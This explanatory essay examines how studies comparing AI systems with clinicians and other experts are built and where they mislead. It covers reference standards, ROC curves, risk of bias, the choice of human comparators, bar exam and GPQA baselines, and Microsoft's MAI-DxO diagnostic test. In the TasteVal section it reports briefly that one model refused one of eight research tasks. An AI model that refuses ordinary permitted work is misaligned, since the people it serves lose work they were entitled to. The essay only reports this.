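# Lessons from medical AI-versus-clinician reviews for claims of human-level AI performance

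## How AI is compared with clinicians, and what two reviews found

A comparison study gives the same or similar cases to an artificial intelligence (AI) system and to people, and compares their results. Medical researchers began to run many such studies in the second half of the 2010s, after deep learning had become mainstream. In deep learning, a network of many layers learns which features of the raw data matter. The method worked well on medical images such as X-rays, photographs of the retina or skin, and slides of tissue. Most of the papers reported that the AI system did as well as doctors or better. Other researchers then collected the papers, checked them against common criteria, and kept finding the same weaknesses in how the comparisons were done.

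People now also cite comparison studies as evidence that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the software they run in) match or beat experts at programming, law, mathematics, science or forecasting. The medical literature is older, and reviewers have had time to examine it study by study, so it is a good place to learn how a comparison can mislead.

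### The parts of a comparison study

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains how such systems are developed, using the example of a classifier that detects a pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around the lung that can make the lung collapse. Developers feed a network raw X-rays that people have labelled as showing a pneumothorax or not. The network adjusts itself until it detects the pixel patterns that go with each label. It can then take a new, unlabelled X-ray and output a likelihood that the image shows a pneumothorax.

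Comparing this classifier with doctors involves six things. The team needs a version of the AI system that stays fixed during the test, and human comparators to measure it against, such as five radiologists from one hospital. It also needs cases, such as 1,000 X-rays from the hospital's archive. The team marks the answers against a reference standard, the answer that counts as true, which might be a CT scan from the same day or the verdict of a panel of senior radiologists. It then uses a measure to turn the marked answers into a score. Finally, it makes a claim, usually in a sentence in the abstract, which is often the only part of the paper that newspapers report.

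A fault in one part of the comparison can spoil the result even if the other parts are sound. If one of the five radiologists also sat on the panel that set the reference standard, the team is marking her partly against her own opinion, and her score will be too high. If the archive holds mostly large, obvious collapses, the classifier and the radiologists will all get similarly high scores, and the team won't learn how well they detect faint ones. Comparisons outside medicine have the same parts. In a programming test, the cases may be bug reports, and the reference standard may be a set of automatic checks that the repaired program has to pass.

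### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Suppose that, according to the reference standard, 100 of the 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax and 900 do not. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the 900. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a reader correctly clears, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The four counts behind these percentages (90 hits, 10 misses, 45 false alarms and 855 correct clearances) form a contingency table. Neither percentage means much alone, since a program that flagged every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

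The classifier outputs a likelihood, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as positive. With a lower threshold, it might catch 97 of the 100 cases but raise 180 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the results at every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The invented classifier's curve passes through (0.05, 0.90) and (0.20, 0.97).

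The area under the curve is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The area measures how well the system ranks cases above non-cases, but not whether an output of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of disease, which is a separate property called calibration.

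A radiologist's yes-or-no answers give a single point on the same plot. If that point lies below the classifier's curve, the classifier could have matched the radiologist's sensitivity with fewer false alarms at some threshold, but if it lies above the curve, no threshold would have achieved this. A team therefore cannot compare the area under the classifier's curve directly with a radiologist's sensitivity and specificity, and any verdict on who did better depends on the threshold the team picked. A larger area also does not necessarily help patients. Nagendran and colleagues warn that it can come with an unacceptable number of false alarms in use.

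### From 82 studies to 14

Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) tried to determine how AI and clinicians compare on these measures across all of medical imaging. For their review, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, they searched four databases for studies published between January 2012 and June 2019. They included studies of any disease if the study compared a deep learning model with health-care professionals on medical images. They excluded studies of waveforms and studies in which the algorithm outlined a structure without classifying a disease.

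The search found 31,587 records, and 82 studies met the criteria. Only 69 of these gave enough data for the reviewers to rebuild a contingency table. Sensitivity in those tables ranged from 9.7% to 100%, and specificity from 38.9% to 100%.

For their main analysis, Liu and colleagues wanted studies with external validation, which means testing a system on data from a source not used to build it. A network can learn quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients, and relying on them will raise its score on other images from that hospital. Twenty-five studies had done an external validation, but only 14 of them had tested the AI system and the professionals on the same sample of images. When the samples differ, the images themselves may account for a gap in scores.

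The 14 studies gave these pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Deep learning models | Health-care professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0–90.2) | 86.4% (79.9–91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1–96.4) | 90.5% (80.6–95.7) |

Liu and colleagues concluded that AI and the professionals performed equivalently. The data are compatible with that conclusion, but the interval for the professionals' specificity is 15 points wide, so they are also compatible with a real advantage of several points for either side. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then rule out anything larger, not just fail to find a difference.

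For this comparison, the reviewers took the contingency table with the highest accuracy from each study, so the pooled figures are close to the best performance on record, not the typical one. The University of Birmingham's press release for the review, *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019), accordingly puts "at best" before the 87%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI at diagnosing disease*, Paul Leeson, an Oxford cardiologist who had founded an AI company, pointed out that the reviewers also had to combine quite different medical problems and types of image, some from research at a very early stage. An average over such a mixture does not describe any particular system that a hospital could buy.

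Liu and colleagues were cautious about their results. One of their major findings was that few studies had external validation or tested AI and professionals on the same sample, and they said that poor reporting made the published accuracies hard to interpret. Most studies did not report missing data. Only four gave the professionals the additional clinical information they would normally have, and few took place in a real clinic. In the press release, Alastair Denniston, one of the senior researchers, said that even in the better studies AI "did not substantially out-perform human diagnosis".

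Some commentary overstated how poor the research was. David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, told the Science Media Centre that only 14 of more than 20,000 published studies, fewer than one in a thousand, had been good enough to use, and that almost all the others could be "safely ignored". But the 20,000 were articles found by a broad search, and most of what such searches find is irrelevant. (Nagendran and colleagues, in a separate search, discarded 8,066 of 8,302 records before reading any in full.) It is fairer to count the 14 against the 82 studies that compared AI with clinicians, which gives about one in six, still a poor proportion.

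The public mainly heard that AI performed as well as clinicians. Researchers at Princeton University put online an annotated copy of one news report, whose headline was that AI may be as effective as "medical specialists". The annotators object that the report leads with AI's success and leaves the weakness of the evidence to an expert near the end. Franz Kiraly, a statistician at University College London and the Alan Turing Institute, considered that weakness the real story: "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy".

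### Risk of bias, and what the abstracts claimed

Nagendran and colleagues examined that standard directly. Their search ran from 2010 to June 2019, so they covered much the same literature as Liu and colleagues. The cardiologist Eric Topol also co-wrote both reviews, so their findings are not fully independent. But Nagendran and colleagues focused on how researchers had designed and reported their studies, and on what they claimed. They decided beforehand not to pool accuracies because they expected the specialties and outcomes to differ too much.

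The review included peer-reviewed reports in English that tested a deep learning algorithm on a clinical problem in medical imaging. Each study had to compare the algorithm with a group of people who had played no part in establishing the correct answers. At least one member of the group had to be an expert, meaning a board-certified specialist, an attending physician or the equivalent. Of the 140 articles the reviewers read in full, 81 met these criteria, and none of those was randomised. The reviewers also found ten registrations of randomised trials, two of which had published results.

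For each of the 81 studies they then estimated the risk of bias with a tool named PROBAST, short for Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool. Wolff, Moons and colleagues, in *PROBAST*, developed it over seven rounds of consultation with 40 experts. They define risk of bias as the presence of shortcomings in design, conduct or analysis that systematically distort the estimate of how well a model performs. The tool consists of 20 questions in four domains:

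- participants: where the data came from and how the researchers selected the people in them;
- predictors: how they defined and measured the information that goes into the model;
- outcome: how they defined and determined what the model is supposed to predict;
- analysis: whether the statistics were appropriate.

Assessors answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. The questions are worded so that yes always means there is no problem. Assessors then rate each domain, and finally the whole study, as low, high or unclear risk.

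Wolff and colleagues leave room for judgement, stating that a single no does not automatically make a domain high risk. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest*, another systematic review, applied a stricter rule. Any answer of no or probably no made a domain high risk, and any high-risk domain made the whole study high risk. The tool also fits image classifiers imperfectly. Wolff and colleagues had in mind models that combine several predictors, such as the rules doctors use to estimate the chance of a blood clot in the leg. An image classifier uses little besides pixels, so Nagendran and colleagues dropped the questions on predictors.

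With those allowances, they rated 58 of the 81 studies (72%) as at high risk of bias, most often because of the analysis. Typical failings were too few participants, the exclusion of some participants from the results, unsuitable measures of performance, and no correction for overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its development data and so performs better there than it will on new data. The work was also hard for outsiders to check, since only four studies had public data, six had public code, and one had both.

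A high rating does not mean that a result is wrong, or even that it flatters the AI system. Bias can make a model look worse than it is as well as better, as Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, point out. The rating means that a reader cannot tell from the study how good the system is. That would be tolerable if the researchers had written accordingly, and most had not. In 77 of the 81 abstracts they commented on how AI and clinicians compared:

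| Description of the AI system in the abstract | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Superior to clinicians | 23 |
| Comparable or better | 13 |
| Comparable | 25 |
| Able to help clinicians perform better | 14 |
| Not superior | 2 |

The top three rows add up to 61 studies whose abstracts described AI as at least comparable with clinicians. Since 58 of the 81 studies had a high risk of bias, at least 38 must have combined that risk with such a claim. Only nine abstracts said that further prospective trials, which enrol patients as they arrive, were necessary, and none of these nine was among the 23 that claimed AI was superior. Only 31 of the 81 discussion sections included a call for prospective work. In seven studies, the researchers suggested that doctors could start using the algorithm now, although only two of the seven algorithms had been tested prospectively in a real clinic. The abstract of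 one retrospective study, which was based on old records, gave a web address where patients could upload their own eye scans.

The two abstracts in the bottom row also warrant some suspicion. Deep learning may have matched clinicians nearly every time a team compared them, or teams whose system lost may not have written up the result or been able to publish it. A review of published papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

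These findings concern systems from before mid-2019, each of which did one narrow task. Newer systems are more capable and the statistical methods for testing them have improved, but the studies seem to have improved less. Moons and colleagues revised PROBAST in 2025, partly because reviews kept finding that most studies of AI prediction models were poorly conducted and reported, and that studies often overstated how useful the models were. The revised tool has 16 questions on how researchers develop a model and 18 on how they evaluate it. Comparison with clinicians remains a standard way to argue that a model is useful. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making in oncology*, a more recent review of cancer models, found that 40 of its 56 studies relied on this comparison.

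### Four readings of "human-level"

Liu and colleagues wrote about "health-care professionals", but the headline writer changed this to "medical specialists". That alters the claim, because phrases like "human-level" or "as good as doctors" have no fixed meaning unless the writer specifies which people the AI is being compared with. Such phrases are used in at least four senses.

The invented classifier has a sensitivity of 90%. If everyone reading the same X-rays raised false alarms at the same rate, people without medical training might detect 20% of the collapsed lungs, junior doctors in an emergency department 75%, radiologists 88% on average, and the best chest radiologist in the country 96%. If "human-level" means as good as the average person, the classifier easily passes, but that is of no medical interest. If it means as good as the average practitioner, here the average radiologist,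 the classifier narrowly passes. If it means as good as the best expert, the classifier fails.

The last possible comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the work, and the result depends on the setting. In a teaching hospital at noon, that person may be a chest radiologist, and the classifier would add little. At three in the morning, it may be a junior doctor, and the classifier would find 15 more cases in every hundred. A rural clinic may have nobody to read the image until next week. This comparison is usually the one that matters when deciding whether to use a system, but it is also the hardest to test, because researchers have to know who does the work now and under what conditions.

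Evidence from dermatology suggests that the choice of reading matters in practice. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians for skin cancer diagnosis*, AI assistance helps generalists more than it helps specialists, and a randomised trial discussed in the review found the same pattern. A system that adds little to a dermatologist's accuracy may still be worth having in a general practice.

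A comparison is misleading when a study tests one kind of person and makes a claim about another. Nagendran and colleagues say this happens most often when a team includes non-experts among its human comparators, which lowers the average human score and makes the AI system look better against "clinicians" than it would have against experts. They accept comparison with junior doctors if the system is meant to help junior doctors and the researchers make that clear. Their own review required only that each study include at least one expert, and Liu and colleagues pooled professionals in general. Both reviews are therefore mainly about the average practitioner, and show little about the best experts and even less about the person who would otherwise have read the image.

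The studies in the two reviews tended to have problems, starting with the choice of human comparators. The groups were small, and some of their members were not experts. The clinicians often worked without information they would have had on the ward. The task was an isolated judgement on an image, which is only a small part of what a clinician does with a patient. Researchers chose test cases that were unlike the patients seen in practice, and frequently took them from the same source as the development data. The data were mostly retrospective, from records whose outcomes were already known. The samples were often too small, and the statistics too weak, to support the claim in the abstract.

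## Who the human comparators are

In the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the "clinicians" mentioned in the abstract were a median of five people, including a median of four experts. Groups ranged from one clinician to 157. At least a quarter of the studies had two experts or fewer. Thirty-six of the 81 studies used only experts, and the other 45 also included non-experts.

Choosing different people can reverse the result of a comparison study even if the AI system, the cases and the reference standard stay the same. The result depends partly on the size of the group, its mix of skills, and how the researchers combine several people's scores into a single human baseline.

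### Small groups

Suppose accuracy on a set of chest X-rays varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and a team averages the accuracy of four radiologists. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of radiologists, which is 6/√4, or 3 points. This is roughly how far the team's average tends to fall from the average of all radiologists.

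With four radiologists, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, or about 9.5 points. This multiplier comes from the t distribution and is larger than the usual 2 because the team also has to estimate the spread among radiologists from the same four people. If the four average 90%, the figure for radiologists in general could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, so the team cannot say whether an AI system with an accuracy of 93% is better or worse than radiologists.

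The next table repeats the calculation for other group sizes. Two, four and nine are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the number of experts per study in the review by Nagendran and colleagues.

| Experts tested | Standard error of their average | 95% interval, either way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 points | 54 points |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 9.5 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
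| 30 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

With two experts, the interval is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100%. Adding more cases won't help much. If the four radiologists read 10,000 images instead of 300, the team would know their accuracy almost exactly but would learn hardly anything more about other radiologists.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the team drew its radiologists at random from the profession. They are often colleagues of the team or volunteers, and no formula corrects for that.

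### Experts and non-experts in one average

Suppose a team tests four experts, who average 90%, and four trainees, who average 78%. The average of all eight is 84%, so an AI system that scores 86% "outperforms clinicians", though it trails the experts by 4 points. Nagendran and colleagues call this dilution of the human average.

The example shows more dilution than is typical. The median number of non-experts across the 81 studies was one, and adding one trainee at 78% would lower the average of four experts only to 87.6%. Researchers can also undo the dilution if a paper gives the experts' results separately. Of the 45 studies with mixed groups, 41 did so, but the detail varied a lot and individual scores were usually in a supplementary appendix.

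Newer medical evidence shows how much the verdict can depend on the group. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, and physicians, pooled 83 studies of generative AI, meaning models such as GPT-4 that write free text, on diagnostic tasks. The studies appeared between June 2018 and June 2024. The models gave the correct diagnosis 52.1% of the time on average. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians, and the reviewers compared the models with all physicians together, with non-experts and with experts:

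| Comparison group | Physicians' lead over AI in accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-expert physicians | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Expert physicians | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The same review found that AI did not differ significantly from physicians overall but was significantly worse than expert physicians. A journalist could accurately report either finding, but the first would be less useful, because "no significant difference" here is compatible with anything from a small lead for the AI to a deficit of 22 points.

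The contrast between experts and non-experts is less secure than it looks in the table. According to the review's list of studies, only three of the 17, all in radiology, tested both groups. Eight tested only experts and six tested only non-experts. The bottom two rows therefore come largely from different studies with different cases, which may explain some of the 15-point gap between them. Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of all the studies in their review as at high risk of bias. The AI results are also out of date, because the models most often compared with physicians were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and developers have since replaced both with much more capable ones.

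A later article, *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, calls the evidence on whether AI can match medical specialists divergent. It contrasts the review by Takita and colleagues with the positive results Tu and colleagues reported for AMIE, a conversational system for diagnostic dialogue. But Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, who are generalists. An AI system can perform worse than specialists and still perform better than generalists, so the two findings may not conflict.

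### The average, the best individual or a panel

Even after choosing suitable human comparators, the team has to decide how to compare their scores with the AI system's. If four radiologists score 97%, 91%, 89% and 83%, their average is 90%. An AI system that scores 93% beats that average and three of the four radiologists, but not the best one.

It may also do worse than the four working together. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, because two of them rarely go wrong on the same case. Real readers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so the gain from pooling is smaller, but it can still change whether the AI or the group does better.

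Recruiting more people makes the average score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, but tends to raise the best score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four people will be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 20 almost two. A team that uses the top score from 20 people therefore sets the AI system a harder test than a team that uses the top score from four, though both would say they had compared it with "the best expert". The top score also partly reflects luck, so the radiologist with 97% would probably do a little worse on another set of X-rays.

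Each of these choices is acceptable if it matches the sense of "human-level" in the claim. A panel is the right baseline where panels do the work, as in breast screening programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram. The same choice applies to the AI, since a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Comparing the best of several AI runs with the average person would favour the AI, and the reverse would favour people.

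### Bar exam candidates and scientists with doctorates

Outside medicine, researchers have been no more careful about whom they test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Wei and colleagues of the human baselines used in AI evaluations. Wei and colleagues describe problems similar to those in the medical reviews: small groups, groups chosen for convenience, people and models given different versions of the test, and no estimate of uncertainty.

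A percentile score can obscure who the human comparators are. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Most of those test-takers were not yet lawyers, so the result did not show that GPT-4 was better at law than nine lawyers in ten, as many people assumed.

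Eric Martínez examined who they were in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, published in 2024. States hold the exam in February and July. The 90th percentile roughly fits the results of February exams in Illinois, and February is when many of the people who failed in July try again. They score well below test-takers in general. Martínez then estimated where the same GPT-4 score would fall among other groups:

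| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July test-takers | below the 69th percentile | about the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

The last row is the closest to a comparison with lawyers, and there GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays. These figures are estimates, because the examiners do not publish all the data Martínez needed, but the correction is clearly downward. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the table does not show how current models would do.

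For science questions, the problem is the word "expert". David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. People who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote the questions, and other specialists from the same field tried to answer them. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with access to the web, and guessing would have given 25%.

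Most claims about AI now refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose questions that the specialists had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had not. The specialists' score on this subset is therefore useless as a human baseline, just as a radiologist's score would be if she were graded only on X-rays she was already known to have read correctly. In 2024 OpenAI recruited a separate group of people with doctorates, who answered about 70% of the Diamond questions correctly. Romero and colleagues also give about 70% for domain experts, compared with 85–88% for leading models.

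Using a separate group of experts is a real improvement, but their areas of expertise matter too. A doctorate in chemistry usually means deep knowledge of a small part of chemistry, while the questions cover the whole subject. This breadth probably explains some of the 30% of questions that the experts missed. The models have outscored scientists with relevant doctorates who worked alone on questions from across their discipline. A panel that passed each question to someone who works on that exact topic would presumably score well above 70%, but the published comparisons do not include one.

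### Recruited researchers and professional persuaders

Some recent teams have put far more effort into finding strong comparators. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models can match human researchers at deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, an ability they call experimental research taste. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to review the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

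The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The researcher, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI coding agent, the same one for every researcher, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. At least two people attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the expert baseline. Each model's result on a task was the average of six attempts.

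The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the expert baseline's processor time divided by the model's processor time to reach the same score. If the best expert on a task takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, based on seven tasks because it refused one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 1.60, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it could have been better or worse than the baseline.

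Comparing the average of a model's runs with the best human attempt puts the model at a disadvantage. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of about three people per task will on average score almost 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 5.5 would probably have had a larger lead over the average expert. This choice of comparator has the opposite effect to the dilution that Nagendran and colleagues describe, and it makes the result more impressive.

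The group is still small, though, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that people's results varied widely. Their intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' runs, but they hold the human results fixed, even though another 24 researchers might have produced different best attempts. With ten people per task, the best attempt would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and since the lower end of the interval for Opus 5.5 is only 1.15, a somewhat stronger human baseline could make its lead uncertain. The lead was also much smaller when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored processor time and compared only final scores. Opus 5.5 then improved on a deliberately weak starting solution by 14% more than the best experts did, with an interval from 1% to 31%.

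The limit of 40 hours of processor time also restricted what the experts could show. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify the final solutions by originality. It rated 20% of the human ones as tuned versions of existing recipes, 72% as combinations of known components and 8% as modifications of a known component. No solution, from people or models, contained a component that was new to the literature. The people were experts, but the test did not elicit the kind of idea the best researchers are known for. The experts did handle random variation better. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

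Human comparators are harder to choose for persuasion, because it isn't obvious who the experts are. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

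It was a good idea to use both debate champions and canvassers. Debate champions have proved their skill in open competition, but skill at winning over judges under tournament rules may not carry over to changing a stranger's mind about a donation. Canvassers may be less gifted speakers on average, but they do this work for a living and are the people an AI system would replace. Using only one group would have left open the objection that champions are the wrong sort of expert or that there are better persuaders than canvassers.

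### A scale of the world population

Romero and colleagues propose a more radical solution: reporting what share of all living people could do what an AI system does, instead of whether the system beats a particular group. A score would then mean the same thing on a law exam as on a physics test.

They start from questions that large numbers of people have already answered, mostly in school assessments and reasoning tests. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5 or more. The next step is to estimate the share *p* of the world population that would answer the question correctly, and to convert that share into a difficulty level:

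L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, one that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and one that one in ten thousand could answer is at level 4. Romero and colleagues found that no single base fits every ability. For "volume", which reflects how long a task takes, each step up in the rated level cut the estimated share of people who succeed to about a thirtieth of its previous value. For spatial reasoning, each step cut it only to about four fifths. Without a correction, level 3 in one ability would not be comparable with level 3 in another.

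Finding *p* is difficult because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate it. In one example, they tell the model that 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international assessment could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. They then ask it what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

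To check such estimates, they gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the same test. This worked well for ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rate.

It worked much less well for TIMSS, an international mathematics and science assessment of children aged roughly 10 and 14. The correlation between the estimated and true rates was between 0.53 and 0.71, depending on the model, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The unadjusted rates therefore tracked the relative difficulty of the questions better than the estimates made with a language model.

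The errors also differed between clusters of countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates therefore carried almost no information. Romero and colleagues argue that the method's errors reflect cultural distance rather than chance, and they expect better models to narrow the gap. That may be right, but most people do not live in English-speaking countries, so a scale of the world population needs good estimates where the current ones are poor.

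The check is also easier than the real task. It extrapolates from some of the pupils who took a test to all of them, whereas the scale has to extrapolate from pupils to everyone alive, including adults who never went to school. Nobody knows the true success rates for the world's population, and the models' estimates of them differ. On the ICAR questions, one model's estimates differed from the sample's success rates by 17 points on average, and another's by 34.

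Even if better data solved these problems, the scale would compare AI systems with the world population, whereas most professional comparisons are with people trained for the task. Romero and colleagues point out that the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so "human-level" in this sense can be easier to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. Far fewer than one person in a thousand is a radiologist, so an AI system could read X-rays better than 99.9% of humanity and still be worse than every radiologist. The scale is more useful for placing radiologists, 15-year-olds and AI systems on the same scale than for setting a single human baseline.

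### When a weaker comparator is the right one

The right comparator is often the person whom the AI system would replace or assist, even if the study could recruit someone more skilled, provided that the claim specifies who the comparator is. For an AI system that would read X-rays overnight, this may be the junior doctor who reads them now. Similarly, if a charity is considering replacing its canvassers with an AI system, those canvassers are the right comparator, even if a debate champion would raise more money.

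The outsiders in the GPQA study, who scored 34%, are another example. They are weak comparators for the claim that a model knows as much as a scientist, but they are the relevant ones for testing whether a model gives non-specialists answers they could not have found on the web.

A claim that AI matches non-experts, rather than experts, still needs its own evidence. Takita and colleagues suggest that generative AI could help where medical resources are limited, since several models did about as well as non-experts. However, their confidence interval is compatible with AI being almost 16 percentage points less accurate than non-experts. A clinic with no specialist to catch errors would need to rule out a gap that large before relying on such a system.

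The person the system would replace may also work with others. If the junior doctor sends every doubtful X-ray to a specialist on call, the AI system has to be compared with the two of them together. If the system is meant to assist the junior doctor, the hospital needs to know how accurate she is both with and without it.

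## The conditions under which humans and AI are tested

In 33 of the 81 imaging studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the clinicians saw only the image, without the patient's symptoms, history or earlier scans. Doctors at work normally have at least some of this information, so a team can recruit excellent radiologists and still get a human baseline that is too low to support its claim.

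A radiologist can reasonably give opposite answers to the same image, depending on what she knows about the patient. Suppose she sees a faint line at the edge of a lung, and such lines are five times as common on X-rays with a pneumothorax as on X-rays without one. If 2% of the patients X-rayed at her hospital have a pneumothorax, the odds are 2 to 98 before she looks and 10 to 98 afterwards, a probability of about 9%. She will probably clear the image. If she also knows that this patient is a tall young man with sudden chest pain, and that 30% of such patients have the condition, the odds are 30 to 70 before she looks and 150 to 70 afterwards, a probability of about 68%, and she will flag it.

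An image-only test is fair in one respect, because the classifier also has only the image. But it measures only how accurately each side diagnoses from the image, while most readers take "outperforms radiologists" to mean that the classifier would diagnose more patients correctly in a hospital. The same problem arises when a team restricts people's tools, time or contact with colleagues, or gives them little reason to try hard.

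### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had solved difficult medical cases about four times as often as physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, each converted into a turn-based exercise. The journal chooses these cases for their difficulty.

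The diagnostician, a person or an AI system, first reads two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a swollen, bleeding throat that antibiotics have not helped. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper answers the questions. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to release a finding only when someone asks for it specifically, and never to interpret results. At first it replied "not available" when the published case did not cover a test, which revealed to the diagnostician that the real doctors had not pursued that line of investigation. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded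 that none had leaked the diagnosis.

A second model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same. Nori and colleagues also estimated what each investigation would cost, at $300 per visit plus the price of the tests. They set aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and ran the system on them only after they had finished designing it.

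MAI-DxO is a harness, software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. It has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the final answer.

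The comparison group was 21 generalist physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. They used the same gatekeeper through a chat window and worked only on the 56 held-out cases.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
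| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' figure covers only 56. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so this mismatch, usually a serious flaw, slightly understates their lead here. Even the best physician, at 41%, did worse than GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

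### What the physicians had to do without

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source. King and Nori (2025) add in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the physicians also worked without colleagues or textbooks. The physicians had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The original hospital cases often took several specialists to solve.

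The panel explains little of the gap, even though it put five simulated doctors against one real doctor working alone. As the table shows, the o3 model scored 78.6% without any panel, and the single panel without a budget added 3.3 points. The panel mainly saved money. Most of the 60-point gap is between one unassisted model and one unassisted physician.

"Unassisted" means different things for a model and a physician. A model's training data includes a vast amount of medical writing, and o3 could draw on whatever it had retained. A family doctor relies on references and referrals because nobody can remember all of medicine. Taking these away removes a large part of how she works, whereas o3 loses very little by having no textbook. o3's recall is a real advantage, and the study is good evidence of it. But no physician in the study had both a library and a specialist on the phone, so it is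 not evidence of how a generalist with that support would have done.

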